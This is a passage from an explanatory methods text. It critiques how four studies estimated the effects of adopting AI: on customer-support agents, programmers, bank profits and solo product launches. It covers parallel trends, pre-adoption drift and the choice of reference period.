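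These limits explain why agents started at different times, but not why a manager sent one agent before another. Agents who later got the assistant were already resolving 2.0 chats an hour, compared with 1.7 for those who never got it. A constant gap would not bias the estimate, but if managers favoured agents who were improving, the estimate would be too high.

Experience is an obvious source of such a differential trend, because new agents improve quickly. Controlling for each agent's months in the job lowers the estimated effect from 0.37 to 0.30 resolved chats an hour. The lower figure, a 15% increase, is the study's main result.

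The event-study plot runs from ten months before an agent got the assistant to five months after. Output rises in the first month with the assistant, rises slightly more in the second, and then stays level. A steady drift would not produce that shape, and any drift must be small because the plot's vertical axis extends down only to −0.2. If the reference is the last month before access, drift alone would have to add 0.086 chats an hour every month to produce an average effect of 0.30 over the six months plotted after access. The earliest coefficient would then be about −0.77, too low to fit on the plot. A drift small enough to fit on the plot, about 0.02 a month, would explain roughly a quarter of the estimate.

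However, the early coefficients describe only some of the agents. New hires replaced agents who left, so at least 296 agents have no data from before they got the assistant. Turnover was so high that two of the alternative estimators could use only five months of data from before access.

The plot would also not show whether managers timed training to an agent's circumstances, for example by waiting until the agent was about to move to easier work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues address this with an instrumental-variable estimate. They predict each agent's start date from the date anyone on the agent's team first got access, which removes the effect of a manager's choices between team members. If managers had favoured agents who were about to improve, this estimate should be lower than the main one, but it is higher, at 0.55 (standard error 0.09). They must still assume that the teams that started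 early were not already improving faster than the others.

The study also tries four newer difference-in-differences estimators and describes the results as similar. All are positive and statistically significant, but they range from 0.22 to 0.58 chats an hour, or 11% to 29% of average output before access. The confidence intervals for the smallest and largest estimates do not overlap.

A randomised pilot with about 50 agents preceded the rollout and might have narrowed this range, but the researchers had no record of which agents were in its control group. They instead compared the 22 pilot agents who received the assistant with all agents who did not yet have it, so the result, 0.20 (standard error 0.09), is another difference-in-differences estimate rather than an experimental one.

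The assistant very likely helped, but 15% is only one of several defensible estimates. The average effect also depends on which agents managers choose to give the tool to. In *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, AI assistance shortened response times by about 12% in the first of five groups of agents and lengthened them by about 9% in the fifth.

### Programmers who decided when to start

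In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests (proposed changes to shared code). *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) found that the average active programmer went from 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026.

The mandate applied to everyone on the same day, so it left no comparison group. The study therefore measures the effect of starting to use AI, and it uses the logs of two coding tools, Cursor and Claude Code, to identify when each programmer started. Programmers chose their own starting month. The main sample runs from January 2024 to April 2026 and includes 451 adopters and 113 programmers who never appear in the logs. Early adopters were already nearly two standard deviations more productive than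 their colleagues.

He and colleagues defend the comparison with an event-study plot that is flat before adoption, though they acknowledge that this supports parallel trends without establishing them. The support is weaker than it looks because the model behind the plot allows for a single company-wide step at the mandate and has no separate term for each calendar month. A flat line in that model mainly shows that adopters' own output was steady before they started, not that their colleagues' output was steady too.

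The choice of model has a large effect on the result.

| Method | Effect on the logarithm of monthly pull requests | Approximate increase |
|---|---|---|
| One step at the mandate | 0.354 | 42% |
| Separate term for every calendar month | 0.201 | 22% |
| Callaway and Sant'Anna's method | 0.162 (not significant) | 18% |
| Imputation method of Borusyak and colleagues | 0.132 (p < 0.10) | 14% |

Output rose across the company in early 2026, including among people who had not yet adopted AI. The first model's estimate of the effect of adoption includes much of that rise, because most programmers had adopted by then. A plot of the months before adoption could not have revealed this problem.

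He and colleagues argue that the last two methods understate an effect that grows as people use AI more. Their argument is worth taking seriously partly because some of the comparison group was using AI. Of the 113 supposed non-adopters, 36 had submitted at least one pull request that the company labelled as AI-made. Another 87 programmers had done so before their first month in the logs, so they had already used AI during some of their "pre-adoption" months. Correcting both problems raises the first estimate in the table from 0.354 to 0.410. But if people without AI also sped up for other reasons, such as pressure from the mandate, the lower estimates are closer to the truth.

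The lower estimates are also imprecise. The estimate of 0.162 is statistically insignificant at the 5% level, so its standard error must be at least 0.08. Its 95% interval therefore includes zero and extends to at least 0.32, an increase of 38%.

Programmers could also have started using AI just as their work was about to change. He and colleagues looked for signs that adopters were working longer or splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a third of the initial jump, and pull requests became longer.

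A move to a new project is harder to rule out. Adoption raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. AI may work better on newer code, or programmers may have tended to try AI when they joined a new project, where they could make changes more quickly anyway. Records of when people changed projects would help separate these explanations.

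He and colleagues show their pre-adoption coefficients only in a plot, and the company's data are confidential, so readers cannot calculate what drift the test would have missed. The results support some increase in pull requests after adoption, but its size depends heavily on how the analysis accounts for the company-wide rise.

### A fall in profits before adoption

Kikuchi (2026), in *The Innovation Tax*, studied AI adoption at American banks and found a clear trend before adoption. Kikuchi counts a bank as an adopter from the quarter in 2023 when it first mentioned generative AI or a related term, including broad phrases such as "digital transformation", in its filings with the US securities regulator. Each bank therefore set its own adoption date, and that date records disclosure, which may come well before or after actual use.

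The main comparison uses ten adopters and 36 other banks. The method, synthetic difference-in-differences, gives more weight to comparison banks whose past profits moved like the adopters' profits. Adoption reduced return on equity (profit as a share of shareholders' capital) by an estimated 4.3 percentage points (standard error 0.9) and return on assets by an estimated 0.46 points (standard error 0.18).

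The plotted coefficients for the four quarters before adoption are all negative, and they become more negative as adoption approaches. When introducing the method, Kikuchi explains that these coefficients should be indistinguishable from zero if the method is valid, but then interprets the fall as the cost of preparing for AI.

That interpretation is possible, because banks that were already paying for hardware and engineers would violate the no-anticipation assumption. But bank profits that were falling for another reason would produce the same coefficients. Other data could help distinguish the two explanations.

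| Evidence | Expected if the fall is preparation cost | Expected if something else caused it |
|---|---|---|
| Items in the banks' accounts | Spending on technology and staff rises | Interest income falls or loan losses rise |
| Start of the fall | After the bank began its AI project | Before the project |
| Size of the fall | Larger at banks that spent more on AI | Unrelated to AI spending |
| Non-adopters with the same earlier fall | No similar recovery | A similar recovery |

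The study already uses regulatory reports that contain income statements, so the first row would be a practical place to start. The last row matters because banks might be more likely to announce AI plans after a poor year. Their profits would then tend to recover even if AI had no effect, as trainees' earnings did after Ashenfelter's dip.

The published figures allow one check on whether preparation costs explain the gaps before adoption. A given cost reduces profit by the same dollar amount whether profit is divided by capital or by assets. Return on equity is typically about nine times return on assets in these data, so preparation costs should reduce it by about nine times as many percentage points. In the last quarter before adoption, the gap is −3.1 points for return on equity and about −0.1 for return on assets, a ratio of roughly 31 instead of nine. The two measures use different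 comparison weights, which could explain some of the mismatch, but preparation costs alone would not produce it.

The dates are another reason for doubt. For any bank that adopted in the first three quarters of 2023, the earliest quarter in the plot ended before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. A claim that banks were spending heavily on generative AI that early would need separate evidence. Silicon Valley Bank also failed in March 2023, after interest rates had risen rapidly and hurt some banks much more than others.

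Even if the preparation explanation is correct, the conclusion depends on the choice of reference period. Return on assets rose by 0.4 points from the last quarter before adoption to the adoption quarter, when the coefficient reached +0.3. An evaluator who used that earlier quarter as the reference would conclude that adoption immediately raised profits. The reference period has to come before preparation spending began if the estimated effect is to include those costs. Kikuchi reports an average decline of 0.46 after adoption, which is hard to reconcile with a coefficient of +0.3 in the adoption quarter and a recovery afterwards.

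The study therefore gives good evidence that adopters' profits were already diverging from those of other banks, but little evidence that AI caused the divergence.

### One release date for everyone

Some evaluations cover AI tools released on a single date instead of in waves. *Generative AI Fuels Solo Entrepreneurship, but Teams Still Lead at the Top* (Kim, Kang and Song, 2026) examines whether ChatGPT encouraged people to launch products alone. It compares the number of launches by solo founders and by teams before and after ChatGPT's release on November 30, 2022. The data cover about 160,000 launches on Product Hunt, a website where entrepreneurs present new software.

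Both groups got access on the same day. The comparison therefore estimates how much more the release affected solo launches than team launches, plus any difference in the two groups' underlying trends.

It also double-counts a founder who stops working with a partner and launches alone, because solo launches go up and team launches go down. Before the release, an average month had about 1,319 solo launches and 346 team launches. If 25 of those teams had become solo launches, the gap between the logarithms of the two counts would have widened by about 0.09, the same as the study's estimate for 2023, with no change in total launches. Kim and colleagues suggest that AI partly replaced co-founders.

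Unlike the previous two studies, this one prints its yearly coefficients and standard errors. The last column below shows what the coefficients would have been if the rise from 2021 to 2022 had continued at the same pace.

| Year | Coefficient relative to 2022 (standard error) | Change from the previous year | If the 2021–22 rise had continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.061 (0.037) | – | – |
| 2020 | 0.047 (0.036) | −0.014 | – |
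| 2021 | −0.105 (0.037) | −0.152 | – |
| 2022 (reference) | 0 | +0.105 | – |
| 2023 | 0.093 (0.031) | +0.093 | 0.105 |
| 2024 | 0.205 (0.036) | +0.112 | 0.210 |
| 2025 | 0.621 (0.046) | +0.416 | 0.315 |

The coefficient for 2021 is significantly different from zero (p = 0.006). Kim and colleagues trace this to three months, February, March and August 2021. When those months are excluded, the coefficient is −0.069 (p = 0.053), so they conclude that the difference was temporary.

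They may be right, because by 2022 the gap had mostly returned to its 2019 and 2020 level. The average coefficient over the four years up to 2022 is almost exactly zero, so using all four years as the baseline would barely change the estimates. But dropping the months that cause a rejection is a way of searching for a flat plot. About two-thirds of the 2021 difference also remains without those months.

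How to interpret the estimates for the first two years after the release depends heavily on whether the dip was temporary. Solo launches gained 0.105 on team launches between 2021 and 2022, before almost anyone had access to ChatGPT. If that gain had continued, it would account for the whole effect in 2023 and 2024. Only the 2025 estimate is clearly larger than the earlier trend would predict.

The breakdown values support the same conclusion. The largest yearly change before the release was 0.152, which gives breakdown values of 0.6 for 2023, 0.7 for 2024 and 1.4 for 2025 if sampling error is ignored. The increase in 2025 is therefore the most robust finding, but it is the hardest to attribute to ChatGPT's release. AI coding tools had improved greatly by then, and an analysis that uses a single release date cannot separate their effect from that of the original chatbot.

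The printed standard errors also allow an estimate of how much steady drift the test would miss. If the three pre-release coefficients have a correlation of 0.5, separate tests would detect a drift of about 0.021 a year half the time. By 2025 that drift would add 0.064, a tenth of the estimate for that year. The test was therefore fairly sensitive to steady drift, and the irregular movement it did detect is the larger concern.

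These calculations probably overstate the precision of the data. Kim and colleagues cluster their standard errors by month, which makes the errors too small if a shift in the gap lasts for several months. That would weaken both the evidence for an effect and the evidence against parallel trends. Their placebo test randomly relabels launches as solo or team, so it does not account for lasting shifts either.

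Another outcome in the same study passed the pre-trend test. It measures how unusual a product's combination of tags is among all products launched that day. The coefficients before the release are between −0.006 and −0.004, with standard errors of 0.007 to 0.009. The coefficients after the release are 0.028 for 2023, 0.037 for 2024 and 0.037 for 2025. With the same assumed correlation, the test would miss a steady drift of 0.0045 a year about half the time. That drift would explain 16% of the 2023 estimate and 36% of the 2025 estimate. The evidence that solo founders' products became more distinctive is therefore stronger than the evidence on the number of launches in the first two years, although drift could still explain part of the later effect.

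### How the studies compare

| Study | Who set the timing | Dates | Evidence before launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Office managers, within limits on training and budget | Several | Plot covering ten months |
| He and colleagues | Each programmer | Several | Flat plot, from a model without calendar-month terms |
| Kikuchi | Each bank, through its filings | Several, based on disclosure | Profits falling over four quarters |
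| Kim and colleagues | OpenAI | One | Launches: one of three years significantly different. Distinctiveness: none |

Only the customer-support study comes close to a staged rollout as defined earlier, in which an organisation decides who receives the system and when. In the programmer and bank studies, the users or firms chose when to adopt, so personal motives and recent performance could affect the timing.

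The four studies' discussions of robustness and parallel trends don't report the power of the pre-trend tests or bounds on the violation. Other evaluations described earlier report one or the other. Zumel Dumlao and colleagues calculated what their test of university grades would miss, and the study of Google's AI summaries gave breakdown values for visits to Wikipedia.

*Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* goes further by testing its methods on simulated data before using confidential records of Canadian firms. The planned analysis compares firms by the share of payroll that goes to jobs AI could do, before and after ChatGPT's release, so it too has a single date. The plan also includes reporting bounds and registering the analysis in advance.

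The study's joint pre-trend test sometimes missed a simulated drift in which productivity grew faster at more exposed firms, by 0.004 log points a year for each standard deviation of exposure. The years after the release are on average 3.5 years later than the years before it, so the drift would add 0.014 log points to the estimated gain per standard deviation. That is almost as large as the steepest gain the study estimated in its main simulated dataset, 0.0144, so such a drift could look like a substantial benefit from AI. A steady drift like this has much less effect on the study's main question, which is whether gains level off at higher exposure.

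The reasons behind the timing are harder to report because evaluators often do not know them. Brynjolfsson et al. interviewed staff and describe the limits on training in detail, but they do not say how a manager chose between members of the same team. He et al. know the month each programmer started, but not why. A short survey of managers or programmers at the time could have collected this information.

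None of these four deployments was a safety measure, for which an evaluator would also need the incident logs.

A shortage of places can also allow researchers to randomise. When Microsoft first sold Copilot, an AI assistant built into its office software, firms could buy only a few licences. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025) reports an experiment in which 66 large firms recruited 7,137 workers, and a random draw gave half of them access. The customer-support company was also short of training places. If it had drawn lots for the order in which agents trained, the researchers would not have had to rule out favouritism by managers.
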